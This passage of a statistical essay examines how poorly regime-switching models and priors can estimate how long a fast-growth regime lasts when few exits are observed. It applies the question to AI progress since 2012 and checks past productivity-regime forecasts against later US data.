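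The likelihood turned out to have several peaks. One of them closely matched Hamilton's estimates, with recessions and expansions of the familiar kind. Two others were higher. The expected lengths in this table come from applying 1/q to Boldin's staying probabilities:

| Sample and peak | Quarterly growth, low and high state | Staying probability, low and high state | Expected length in quarters, low and high state | Log-likelihood |
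|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–1984, Hamilton's peak | −0.31%, 1.14% | 0.75, 0.91 | 4.0, 11 | −177.73 |
| 1952–1984, first rival | −1.57%, 0.85% | 0.21, 0.96 | 1.3, 26 | −175.61 |
| 1952–1984, second rival | −2.09%, 0.81% | 0.00, 0.97 | 1.0, 39 | −175.56 |
| 1952–1994, first rival | −1.55%, 0.81% | 0.24, 0.97 | 1.3, 32 | −210.27 |
| 1952–1994, second rival | −2.11%, 0.77% | 0.00, 0.98 | 1.0, 50 | −210.47 |

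On the same data, the expected length of an expansion is 11 quarters at one peak of the likelihood and 39 at another, and the data are about nine times as likely at the 39-quarter peak. The rival peaks also don't describe the business cycle. In the longer sample, the second rival's low state is more likely than not in only three quarters, in 1958, 1974 and 1980, when output fell by more than 2%, so it separates sharp one-quarter drops from all other quarters.

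When Boldin extended the sample by even two years, to 1986, the likelihood peak at Hamilton's estimates disappeared. Those estimates still identified the mild recession of 1990–91, which the rival estimates missed. So the fit with the lower likelihood was arguably the more useful description, but an analyst without the NBER's dates would have had no reason to prefer it.

Boldin's estimates got worse when he let the noise and the lag effects differ between regimes, because the procedure sometimes used the low state to fit a handful of bad quarters almost perfectly. A simpler version, without lag effects and with every regime lasting at least two quarters, gave plausible estimates that held up across samples, though it fitted less well. He preferred a version with three regimes (recession, rapid recovery and normal growth) that had to follow one another in that order.

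Boldin thought that the likelihood inherently has multiple peaks when such models are fitted to output data. He did not expect EM or Gibbs sampling to solve the problem, since both use the same likelihood. EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can still converge to a peak that isn't the highest. Hamilton's later fit to GDP, which leaves out the lag effects, agrees well with the NBER's dates, so the extra parameters probably cause much of the problem. This is a reason to use the simplest model available for a short AI series.

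### A rough fit to AI data

The ECI has only 13 quarterly gains, so the calculation below can be done by hand. It assumes normal noise of the same size in every quarter and a series that starts in the slow state. The two-state rows include only the stated sequence of states, so the full likelihoods would be somewhat higher.

| Description of the 13 gains | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Expected length of the fast state |
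|---|---|---|---|
| One constant average | 2 | −28.7 | – |
| Gains that rise steadily over time | 3 | −26.0 | – |
| Slow for four quarters, then fast | 5 | −23.5 | Infinite |
| The same, but slow again in the first three quarters of 2025 | 5 | −27.7 | 5 quarters |

A slow regime followed by a fast one fits best, with averages of 0.1 and 4.0 points a quarter. Twice its log-likelihood gain over a constant average is 10.3, above the 5% threshold of 7.8 for an ordinary likelihood-ratio test with three extra parameters. But that threshold doesn't apply, for the reasons above, and only a bootstrap could show how often 13 quarters of noise around a constant average would produce a gain this large.

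The comparison with steadily rising gains is closer. The Akaike criterion is 57.0 for the switch and 58.0 for the steady rise, and the Bayesian criterion is 59.8 for the switch and 59.7 for the steady rise (lower is better on both). These differences would be too small to distinguish a change of regime from gradual acceleration even if the criteria were reliable here.

The last two rows differ only in whether they treat three middling quarters, with gains of 2.0, 2.9 and 2.5 points, as fast or slow. Calling them slow matches the gains a little better but requires two more switches, each of which lowers the likelihood. It also reduces the expected length of the fast state from infinity to five quarters. Calling them fast gives a higher likelihood overall, with no exit from the fast state and an estimated q of zero.

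Letting each state have its own noise level, as many packages do, would make the likelihood unbounded. Three of the gains are exactly zero because the record score didn't change. A slow state with an average of zero fits those three quarters perfectly, and the likelihood rises without limit as that state's noise shrinks. A criterion by Smith, Naik and Tsai, which Hamilton describes as a way of choosing the number of regimes, also fails. With two states and one average for each, its penalty divides by the number of periods in each state minus four, which is close to zero for the slow state because it has about four quarters.

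### Warning signs in software output

Most packages will print a transition matrix and an expected duration whether or not the data support them. These are reasons to distrust the output:

- Different starting values lead to different estimates. The analyst should run the fit from many starting points and report the durations at every peak with a similar likelihood, since the highest peak may describe something other than fast and slow growth.
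- A staying probability sits at 0 or 1, or at a limit that the software imposes. For US GDP, Kasahara and Shimotsu kept every transition probability at 0.05 or above to stop the likelihood from growing without limit. In a two-state model, this caps the expected duration at 20 quarters, whatever the data show.
- One state has a noise level close to zero, or covers only one or two observations. The procedure may also fail to converge while the likelihood keeps climbing, as some of Boldin's fits did after 200 rounds.
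- The states differ in noise and hardly at all in average growth. With two regimes and separate noise levels, the US GDP data split into calm and volatile periods, and the length of a calm period is not the length of a fast one.
- The expected duration changes greatly when the analyst adds or removes a year of data.
- The exit probability has a small standard error although the sample contains few exits. Such errors assume that the estimates are roughly normal in large samples. This had no proof for Hamilton's 1989 model until Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Regime Switching Econometric Models*, supplied one, and their proof requires the true values to lie inside the permitted range, not at its edge.
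- In a Gibbs run, the two averages swap places partway through. Nothing in the model fixes which state is number one, so the sampler can exchange the labels, and the reported q then blends the exit probabilities of both states. Requiring the fast average to be the higher one prevents this.

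## What one or two regime shifts can reveal about the exit probability

The fit to the ECI put the exit probability at zero because the fast state had lasted nine quarters without a clear end. The states in that fit were also uncertain. If an analyst knew exactly which periods were fast, the estimate would depend on two counts: n, the number of periods in which the fast regime could have ended, and k, the number in which it did. Even then, the expected duration would be uncertain by a factor of more than 20 after two exits.

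### The likelihood for q

Each of the n periods ends the regime with probability q and continues it with probability 1 − q, so the likelihood is

q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k)

It is highest at q = k/n, which makes the estimated duration n/k, the number of fast periods divided by the number of exits.

The standard error of k/n is √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing by q and writing k for nq gives a relative error of √((1 − q)/k), which is close to 1/√k when q is small. The duration 1/q has about the same relative error. For the ten postwar US expansions that ended by 2004, the relative error is about 31%, so the estimated duration of 18.3 quarters has a standard error of 5.6 quarters. With two exits the relative error is about 70%, and with one it is about 100%. Reducing it to 10% requires about a hundred exits. The US economy produced ten in 57 years, so at that rate a hundred would take more than five centuries.

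The number of periods affects this error only through the number of exits. If two records each contain one exit, the longer one gives a larger estimate of the duration, but not a more precise one in relative terms.

### Fourteen years without an exit

If the fast regime is the whole era since 2012, then n is 14 years and k is 0. The likelihood is (1 − q)^14, which is highest at q = 0, so the estimated duration is infinite. The standard-error formula also gives zero at q = 0, so an analyst who applied it would conclude that the regime is certainly permanent. The formula fails because the best estimate is at the edge of the permitted range, where the likelihood is still rising towards negative values of q.

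A better approach is to ask how large q could be before 14 years without an exit became implausible. Setting (1 − q)^14 equal to 0.05 gives q = 0.19, the one-sided 95% upper bound. An exit probability of 0.19 means an average duration of only 5.2 years. So the same record gives a best estimate of forever and can't rule out a regime that lasts five years on average. This is how probable the record is under several values in between:

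| Expected duration in years | Exit probability q | Chance of 14 years without an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 49% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99% |

The record is only twice as likely under a permanent regime as under one with an average length of 20 years, and only slightly more likely than under one with an average length of 100. This is called weak identification, meaning that very different parameter values fit the data almost equally well. For a regime that began in 2024 and has lasted two full years, the bound on q is 0.78, which corresponds to a duration of 1.3 years, so the data rule out almost nothing.

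Estima, a statistical software company, says on its help page *Switching Models* that an analyst who has a one-time change at a particular date usually needs a structural-break model, and that a Markov-switching model is the option most likely to give unreasonable results. But a fixed-break model doesn't estimate how long the new regime will last, so a forecaster who wants a duration can't avoid the problem by choosing the simpler model. With no exits on record, any finite estimate has to draw on something besides the current spell.

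### What a prior adds

A prior can supply that outside information. The Gibbs sampler's prior is Beta(a, b), where a and b are the numbers of imaginary exits and stays. After k exits in n periods, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely. After 14 years without an exit the posterior is Beta(1, 15), and the chance that the regime survives the next year is 15/16. If it does, the chance for the following year is 16/17, then 17/18, and so on. In the product of these fractions everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

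P(at least h more years) = 15/(15 + h)

The chance of ten more years is therefore 15/25, or 60%. The chance of h more years falls to one half at h = 15, so the median time left is 15 years.

The posterior mean of the number of further years the regime lasts is infinite. It equals the sum, over every h from 1 upwards, of the chance that the regime lasts at least h more years, which is 15/16 + 15/17 + 15/18 + …. The first 15 terms are each at least 15/30, so they add up to at least 7.5. The next 30 terms are each at least 15/60, so they also add at least 7.5. Every further block, twice as long as the last, adds at least 7.5 more, so the sum grows without limit.

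The expected time left is infinite because q could be tiny. Under this posterior there is a 1.5% chance that q is below 0.001, which would mean an average duration of over a thousand years. If the forecaster caps the time left at 100 years, its expected value is 30 years. It rises to 63 years with a cap of 1,000 years, and to 97 years with a cap of 10,000. Because the mean depends on the cap, a median or a survival probability is a much better summary.

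With a beta prior, the posterior mean of 1/q is (a + b + n − 1)/(a + k − 1) if a + k is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With a uniform prior, the mean is therefore finite only if at least one exit has been observed. The next table compares the uniform prior with two others. Beta(½, ½), the Jeffreys prior, is a standard choice for an unknown proportion and puts more weight than the uniform prior on values near 0 and 1. Beta(2, 8) corresponds to having seen two exits in ten earlier years.

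| Prior | Ten more years, start 2012 | Median years left, start 2012 | Mean duration, start 2012 | Ten more years, start 2024 | Median years left, start 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) | 77% | 43 | Infinite | 43% | 7 |
| Uniform | 60% | 15 | Infinite | 23% | 3 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 48% | 9 | 23 years | 26% | 4 |

All three calculations use the same data. For the era since 2012, changing the prior moves the median from 9 years to 43. The chance that the regime's expected duration is more than a century is 41% under the Jeffreys prior, 14% under the uniform prior and 2% under Beta(2, 8). Fourteen years without an exit make high values of q unlikely, but they provide almost no information about how to divide the remaining probability between q = 0.02 and q = 0.002. That division depends on the prior, and long-range forecasts depend mostly on that division.

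The uniform prior also favors short regimes, though it looks neutral. Before any data arrive, it puts the chance of an exit in the first year at one half and the chance that a regime lasts more than 14 years at 1/15. Someone who believed this would find the length of the deep-learning era very surprising. For the regime that began in 2024, the probability of surviving h more years is 3/(3 + h). Two years of data hardly change the prior's bias, so it gives the lowest chance of ten more years in that column. A forecaster can choose a more sensible prior by looking at how long fast progress lasted in other technologies.

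### Laplace, Gott and the Lindy effect

The one-year figure of 15/16 comes from Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession, which gives the next trial a success probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Applying the rule for h successive years gives 15/(15 + h).

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived nearly the same formula from a different argument. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that he was a random intelligent observer and calculated 95% limits of 0.2 million to 8 million years for the total longevity of the human species. His rule applies to anything with a known age. If the moment of observation isn't special, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime, so the chance that the thing lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). A regime that is 14 years old therefore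 has a 14/(14 + h) chance of lasting at least h more years. The chance of ten more years is 58% and the median time left is 14 years, almost exactly the uniform-prior results. The 95% interval for the time left runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age, or from about four months to 546 years.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's derivation doesn't support these forecasts. The argument from a random moment is correct when the forecaster knows that something is in progress but not how old it is. Once the forecaster learns the age t, the chance of h more years is the prior chance of a total lifetime above t + h divided by the prior chance of one above t. The forecast then depends on the prior for lifetimes, not on the random moment, and Gott's rule holds for only one prior. The uniform prior on q comes close to that prior, because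 under it the chance of a lifetime above t years is 1/(t + 1).

One of Caves's examples shows what a forecaster loses by using only a spell's age. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won a World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning one by 2005. Assuming that every club had the same chance each year gives 26%. They won in 2005. One result proves little, but the second forecast was based on relevant information that the first left out. For AI, the equivalent information would be an exit rate from comparable spells.

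In *Space Longevity*, Gott defends the rule with a test on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. His 95% interval for their remaining time in office was right for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. This supports the rule as an average over many things observed on the same day, the use that Caves accepts. In an earlier critique, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves objects that the interval is so wide that anyone could have succeeded with one like it. A better test would check the high probabilities that the rule gives to very long durations.

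Those probabilities are implausible for AI. The rule gives the deep-learning regime a 9% chance of lasting another 140 years, and the uniform prior gives it 10%. If the regime is defined by training compute doubling every six months, lasting that long would require 280 more doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^84, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Caves recommends the rule only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale, but AI has several time scales, set by physical and economic limits.

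The related Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books and technologies, to have a longer life ahead of them the longer they have already lasted. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signs of alien technology, writes it as

expected further lifetime = c × present age

where c is a positive constant, and shows that lifetimes must then follow a power law. Solving the equation gives the chance of h more years at age t as (t/(t + h))^(1 + 1/c). If c = 1, so that the regime can expect to last as long again as it already has, the chance of ten more years is 34% and the median is 5.8 years. Gott's rule also seems to imply that a thing will last about as long again, but there the present age is the median time left and the mean is infinite. For the deep-learning era, the two readings of the same slogan give medians of 5.8 and 14 years.

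Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) shows that the Lindy effect is compatible with the two-state model, in which a regime's age has no effect on how much longer it lasts, if the rate of ending is constant but unknown. Under a uniform prior, the chance of an exit in the next year is 1/16 after 14 years without one and would be 1/30 after 28. The exit probability q stays the same, but the forecaster learns that it is probably small. Under a beta prior, the chance of surviving h more years falls roughly in proportion to h^−(a + k) when h is large, where a is the number of imaginary exits in the prior and k is the number of real ones. While k = 0, the prior alone determines the exponent.

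### Counting one exit or two

The three definitions of the regime also differ in how many exits they count, and the number of exits matters more than the number of years. If the 2024 acceleration counts as an exit, and the regimes before and after it have the same exit probability, the record since 2012 has one exit in 14 years. Pooling the three AI booms instead gives two exits in about 39 years. The forecasts below use a uniform prior, and the intervals for the expected duration use the exact binomial method. These intervals are two-sided for records with exits, and for records without exits they are the one-sided bounds already given.

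| Record | Fast years n | Exits k | Best estimate of expected duration, years | 95% interval, years | Chance of ten more years | Median years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2012, no exit | 14 | 0 | Infinite | Above 5.2 | 60% | 15 |
| Since 2012, with 2024 as an exit | 14 | 1 | 14 | 3 to 550 | 35% | 6 |
| Three AI booms | 39 | 2 | 19.5 | 6 to 160 | 50% | 10 |
| Since 2024, no exit | 2 | 0 | Infinite | Above 1.3 | 23% | 3 |

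Counting the 2024 acceleration as a change of regime moves the median forecast for the era since 2012 from 15 years to 6, without any new measurements. It also changes what is being forecast, since the 6 years are the time left at the present pace, which could end because progress gets even faster.

The pooled record gives a mean duration of 19.5 years from the likelihood and 20 years with the uniform prior. This agreement is mildly reassuring, because the two observed exits now outweigh the equivalent of one exit that the prior adds. The interval of 6 to 160 years is still too wide for most planning. The estimate also depends on when the second AI winter ended. If it ended in 1993, the booms include 58 fast years instead of 39, and the likelihood estimate rises to 29 years.

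Averaging only the two finished booms, which lasted 18 and 7 years, gives 12.5 years. This is too low if all the booms have the same exit probability, because it excludes the current boom just for being unfinished.

### Monthly data

Splitting 14 years without an exit into 168 months adds no information about the exit probability. If the monthly exit probability is q_m, the likelihood of 168 months without an exit is (1 − q_m)^168. Surviving a year means surviving twelve months, so the yearly exit probability q satisfies 1 − q = (1 − q_m)^12, and the monthly likelihood equals the yearly likelihood, (1 − q)^14. The 95% lower bound on the regime's mean duration falls from 5.2 years to 4.7, but only because the yearly model counts the year of exit as a whole year.

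A uniform prior on the monthly exit probability is a slightly different assumption from a uniform prior on the yearly one. Under the monthly prior, the probability that the regime lasts at least h more months is 169/(169 + h), so the chance of ten more years is 58% instead of 60%, and the median remaining duration is 14 years instead of 15. With two exits, the relative error of the estimated exit probability is 69% for yearly data and 71% for monthly data.

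Where good monthly measurements exist, they give better estimates of average growth in each regime than annual data do, and they date each switch more precisely. But they don't increase the number of exits observed.

### Dating the start after seeing the data

The likelihood (1 − q)^14 treats 2012 as a start date chosen in advance, but people chose it afterwards, based on the progress that followed. Starting the count at the beginning of the latest fast spell guarantees that k is zero if that spell is still going, because an ongoing spell can't contain an exit. The same procedure would give k = 0 even in a series that left the fast state every other year. The length of the spell is still evidence, but the procedure discards every earlier exit. Pooling the booms reduces this bias by starting the count in 1956.

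The first years of a regime also should not count as evidence that it will last, because the analyst needed them to recognise it. If it took two fast years to recognise the regime that began in 2012, only 12 years count as evidence. The uniform prior then gives a 57% chance of ten more years and a median of 13 more years, so the correction is small. For the regime that began in 2024, the same correction leaves no evidence. The probability of lasting h more years becomes 1/(1 + h), the forecast from the prior alone, with a median of one year.

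Epoch chose the break date that best fitted data through December 2025. The fast growth of 2024 and 2025 determined that date, so it can't also confirm that the regime lasts. The first independent evidence is from 2026, when the ECI's gains in the first two quarters were close to the fast state's average. Counting only this evidence, the regime has survived two quarters.

An error of a year or two in the start date matters much less for a long regime. If the fast regime in compute began in 2010, its chance of lasting ten more years under the uniform prior rises only from 60% to 63%.

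Choosing which technology to study can also introduce bias. Suppose observers follow 20 technologies, each with an exit probability of 0.19, and then write about whichever has grown fast for longest. Each has a 5% chance of growing fast for 14 years, but the chance that at least one does is 64%. The upper bound of 0.19 would then mean little, because the technology was chosen for its long run. AI was already an established field in 2012, so this bias is probably smaller for AI than for a technology unknown before its boom. Measuring the bias would require a list of the technologies that might have been chosen instead.

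### Asking during a spell

Forecasters ask how long fast progress will last while it is happening. Long spells cover more dates than short ones, so the spells in progress on a random date are longer than average. If spell lengths are geometric with exit probability q, the mean total length is (2 − q)/q for spells in progress and 1/q for all spells. With q = 0.05, these means are 39 and 20 periods. An analyst who treated spells in progress as typical would therefore overestimate the expected duration by a factor of almost two.

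Caves's analysis implies that a forecast for AI needs no correction for length bias once the age is known, because two effects cancel. A spell of total length T is T times as likely to be in progress on a random date as a spell of length 1, and if it is in progress, the chance that its age is exactly 14 is 1/T. The product is the same for every T of at least 14, so the forecaster only has to discard lifetimes shorter than the observed age. Gott also endorsed a Bayesian derivation of his rule that includes the factor 1/T but omits the factor T, and therefore wrongly treats the present age as evidence against very long lifetimes.

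The cancellation requires that the chance of a spell starting on a given date does not depend on how long it will last, and that the forecaster would have asked whatever the spell's age. A forecaster who asks only after 14 impressive years has selected on the outcome, as in the example of the 20 technologies.

### Simulations of small samples

All these calculations assume that the analyst knows which periods were fast. The estimates are worse when the analyst has to infer them from noisy data, and simulations give some idea of how much worse.

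Kasahara and Shimotsu simulated 1,000 series from Hamilton's 1989 estimates for the US economy. Nominal 95% intervals for the chance that an expansion continues contained the true value 91.6% of the time in series of 200 quarters and 94.2% of the time in series of 800. These are good results, but at Hamilton's estimates there are on average about 14 exits from expansion in 200 quarters and about 55 in 800, far more than in any AI series.

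Psaradakis and Sola (1998), in *Finite-sample properties of the maximum likelihood estimator in autoregressive models*, found that the usual large-sample approximations can often be poor at the sample sizes typical of annual and quarterly series. Psaradakis and Sola (2017), in *Markov-Switching Models with State-Dependent Time-Varying Transition Probabilities*, simulated series of 100 to 6,400 observations in which the rule governing the switches itself changed at random. When they fitted a model that ignored those changes, the estimates of many parameters had skewed, fat-tailed distributions at 200 observations or fewer. The distributions improved in longer samples, but estimates of the parameters that set the transition probabilities were still clearly biased at 6,400. If the chance that an AI boom ends has changed since the 1970s, a longer record won't correct an estimate that assumes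 it has stayed the same.

The clearest evidence that exits matter more than observations comes from Erlandsson (2005), in *Transition Variables in the Markov-switching Model*. He simulated series of 100 to 1,000 observations and tested whether an outside variable helped to predict the switches, when in truth it had no effect. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. These are the error rates he found for variables with no persistence and for strongly persistent ones:

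| Switches to the regime in the sample | Wrong findings, no persistence | Wrong findings, strong persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 11.2% |

The test needed almost 30 switches to work properly. When Erlandsson reduced the noise so that the states were easy to tell apart, about ten were enough. When he tested possible predictors of US recessions, eight were significant at the 1% level under the standard test, and one was under a test with simulated critical values.

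Erlandsson's error rates don't apply directly to a constant q, because he studied changes in the exit probability, which are harder to estimate. But they are a strong reason to doubt claims that a variable such as investment or chip supply explains when fast AI progress starts or stops. With one or two switches, a test will often find such a link where there is none. Having many subjects doesn't always solve the problem. In *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter*, a study motivated by students who drop out of mathematics courses, Okuyama, Schaffland and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that effects on within-person switching stayed weakly identified.

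### The peso problem

When a sample lacks a rare event that could have happened, economists call it a peso problem. In the early 1970s the Mexican peso had a fixed exchange rate against the dollar, yet peso deposits paid higher interest than dollar deposits because investors were allowing for a devaluation, which came in 1976. Estimating the chance of devaluation from the fixed-rate years alone would have given zero, because those years contained no devaluation. The deep-learning era gives q = 0 for the same reason.

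Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (1997), in *"Peso Problem" Explanations for Term Structure Anomalies*, use the term more broadly, for any sample in which states occur much more or less often than their true probabilities imply, and this distorts the statistical results. They studied a theory that long-term interest rates are averages of expected future short-term rates, plus a constant, which US data appeared to contradict. They suggested that investors had reasonably expected a regime of high interest rates to occur more often than it did in the US sample, and that bond prices reflected this expectation.

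They acknowledged that such an explanation is always available and can't be tested with the short sample it is meant to explain. Likewise, anyone can say that AI's fast regime will end but hasn't yet, and 14 years of data can't refute this. With an annual exit probability of 0.05, a 14-year record would contain no exit 49% of the time.

They estimated one regime-switching model from seven countries at once, so that the other countries could supply the states missing from the US data. This made the evidence against the theory considerably weaker, but it was still somewhat implausible that the model had produced the US data. The fit became good only when they also let the extra return on long-term bonds vary moderately over time.

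Pooling the AI booms takes the same approach and needs the same strong assumption that every series comes from one underlying process. Bekaert and colleagues defended their assumption by arguing that developed countries face similar technological shocks and have similar political economies. The defence is weaker for AI, because training compute took three times as long to double during the first two booms as it has in the present one. The earlier booms also ended in a loss of funding and confidence, which may be a poor guide to how a fast regime in compute or capabilities would end.

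## How regime durations estimated for US productivity have fared

Economists have also had to estimate the length of fast-growth regimes from very few switches. US productivity growth appears to have changed pace three times since 1947, and several researchers have published estimates from switching models fitted to it. Some of those estimates are more than twenty years old, so we can check them against later data.

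Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is output growth minus the contributions of capital and labour. The economist John Fernald compiles a quarterly TFP series that also adjusts for changes in how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

### Sixty quarters from three switches

Foerster and Matthes (2021), in *Learning about Regime Change*, fitted a switching model to Fernald's productivity series from 1947 to 2019. Average growth switches between 1.95% a year in a high regime and 0.50% in a low one, and the noise switches independently between two levels. The probability of staying in the same regime from one quarter to the next is 0.984 for the high regime and 0.985 for the low one, so the regimes are expected to last about 63 and 67 quarters. Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman (2020) used an earlier version of this work in *The Highs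 and Lows of Productivity Growth*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco letter. They reported growth of 2.0% a year in the high regime and 0.6% in the low one, with an average regime lasting about 60 quarters, or 15 years.

Fernald himself dates high growth to 1947–1973 and 1996–2004, and low growth to 1974–1995 and 2005 to the end of the data. That makes three switches in 73 years, two of them exits from high growth. The mean duration is therefore 18 years for high growth (36 years divided by two exits) and 37 years for low growth (37 years divided by one exit). Pooling the regimes gives 24 years (73 divided by three), well above the letter's 15. The model's figure is lower because it counts fractions of a switch in doubtful periods, such as the 1970s. A 15-year mean over 73 years corresponds to about five switches.

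Both staying probabilities have standard errors of 0.02, which is larger than the exit probabilities. An interval of two standard errors around 0.985 runs from 0.945 to more than 1, so the expected duration could be anywhere from 18 quarters to infinity. The exact method for two exits in 36 years gives a similar answer for the high regime, a 95% interval of about 5 to 150 years. Matthes and Seitelman reported their estimate of 60 quarters without an interval.

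The TFP data also provide little evidence that average growth has two regimes. When both models allow two noise levels, the log-likelihood is −763 with one average growth rate and −761 with two. Twice the gain is about 4, below even the ordinary likelihood-ratio test's threshold of 7.8. Foerster and Matthes chose two regimes partly because a full model of the economy fits better with two.

### The forecast for 2025

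Matthes and Seitelman put the chance that the economy was in the low regime at the end of 2019 at about 75%. If each regime has an exit probability of 1/60 a quarter, the series spends half its time in each over the long run. The chance of low growth therefore starts 25 points above one half, and this excess shrinks by 2/60 each quarter. The four quarters of 2025 come 21 to 24 quarters later, when the excess is down to 11 or 12 points. The chance of low growth in 2025 is then 62%, and expected growth is

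0.62 × 0.6% + 0.38 × 2.0% = 1.1%

Matthes and Seitelman gave the same 1.1% and a probability of around 60%. They gave 0.6% for a forecaster who assumed that low growth would continue.

The forecast hardly depends on the estimated duration. Expected growth would have been 1.3% with 18-quarter regimes and 0.95% with regimes that never end. Growth in 2025 therefore could not show whether the 60-quarter estimate was right.

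The San Francisco Fed's cyclically adjusted measure grew by only 0.2% over the four quarters of 2025, according to *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. This is below both forecasts, but a single year is a weak test. Growth over the four quarters is the average of the four quarterly rates, and quarterly noise of 3.3 points leaves a standard deviation of about 1.7 points in that average. The model's probability of growth of 0.2% or less was therefore 30%. Growth that low is less than twice as likely in the low regime as in the high one, so it raises the chance that the economy was in the low regime in 2025 only from 62% to about 74%.

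### Claims that AI has started a high-growth regime

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he thinks the economy is moving from investment in AI to a "harvest phase". Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who infers that AI has contributed a lot because output in information and communication technology has risen while employment has fallen.

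Both claims concern labour productivity. Brynjolfsson's figure assumed that GDP grew at a 3.7% annual rate in the fourth quarter, but official data released on 20 February 2026 put the rate at 1.4%. A government shutdown was part of the reason growth was that low. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* puts labour productivity growth for 2025 at about 1.9%, just below its long-run average.

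*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), points out that labour productivity can also rise when firms shed workers they no longer need. According to a Chinese summary of the CSIS analysis, 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), labour productivity grew 2.5% over the four quarters to early 2026, while the San Francisco Fed's adjusted total factor productivity grew 0.07%. The analysis also finds that the extra workers firms kept during the pandemic help to explain which industries' productivity growth sped up, while none of six measures of AI exposure does. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that most of the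 recent pickup predates generative AI.

Estimates from switching models are more cautious than Brynjolfsson's view. The Cleveland Fed (2025) put the probability that productivity was in a high-growth regime at 41%. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) update the model behind the 2020 forecast and find no strong evidence yet of a shift in two well-known productivity measures. But they note that the early stages of the 1990s surge produced similarly mixed signals, so a high-growth regime could have begun without showing clearly in the data.

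### Kahn and Rich's model of the 1990s speed-up

The 41% comes from a model by James Kahn and Robert Rich, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), they examined whether the fast productivity growth since 1995 would last. Quarterly growth in output per hour had averaged 2.2% since the war, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and it also rises and falls with the business cycle. Because this makes changes in the trend hard to see, they looked for other series with the same long-run trend.

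Standard growth theory implies that if technology raises output per hour faster, pay per hour and consumption per hour of work should eventually grow faster by the same amount. Kahn and Rich used both of these series but left out capital per hour, because its level should jump when the growth rate changes. Their model has a common trend that switches between high and low growth, and a common business cycle with its own two regimes. Hours worked, with their own trend removed, help identify the cycle.

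With data to mid-2002, the model gave a 97% probability of high growth. With only output per hour and hours, the probability was about 50%, so productivity data alone were not enough to tell whether a switch had happened. Adding either pay or consumption changed the probability substantially.

An analyst of AI could combine capability scores, time horizons and training compute in the same way, but no theory as well established as the one Kahn and Rich used implies that these share a trend. Adding series also doesn't always help. When Kahn and Rich later added stock market data, it mostly made the probabilities more volatile, which is a reason for caution about using AI companies' share prices.

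Kahn and Rich's model detected the speed-up fairly well. The probability of high growth passed 0.9 when calculated only from data up to early 1999, and 0.95 with data up to the end of that year. Looking back from 2002, they dated the switch to between late 1997 and early 1998 and claimed that the model had detected it within two years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, they claimed detection within one quarter, so the claim depends on how an analyst measures the delay.

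This test was also easier than a real forecast. Kahn and Rich used revised data, and they estimated the parameters from the full sample because a shorter one would contain too few switches to estimate the transition probabilities. Even so, the model gave false alarms. The probability of a return to high growth reached 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992, and later data cut all three to 0.10 or less. The model without pay and consumption gave fewer false alarms but missed the real switch.

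### The slowdown that looked like a false alarm

In their November 2006 article *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich repeated the exercise with the data available at each date, before later revisions. The model still detected the 1990s speed-up within about two years. They then used the model to judge whether the fast regime was still going.

From the third quarter of 2005, the model signaled a possible return to low growth because growth in real pay had slowed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised pay growth upward, and the probability of low growth fell below 0.05. Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm and wrote that the trend remained strong, at nearly 3% a year.

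Later work dates the end of the fast regime to before their article. Matthes and Seitelman date the start of low growth to 2004, and the Cleveland Fed dates the change to 2005. DeLong (2014), in *Potential Output and Total Factor Productivity since 2000*, reports Fernald's finding that productivity growth slowed before the Great Recession, and says he was slow and reluctant to accept its implications. So the 2005 warning was probably right, though it had been dropped after the data were revised.

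The Cleveland Fed says that the model later detected the 2005 change within about two years. If so, the signal came soon after the 2006 article. At that time, the exit probability of about 1.1% a quarter from the 2003 paper would have implied a 64% chance that the fast regime would last another ten years, although it had probably already ended.

### French's evidence that shifts are rare

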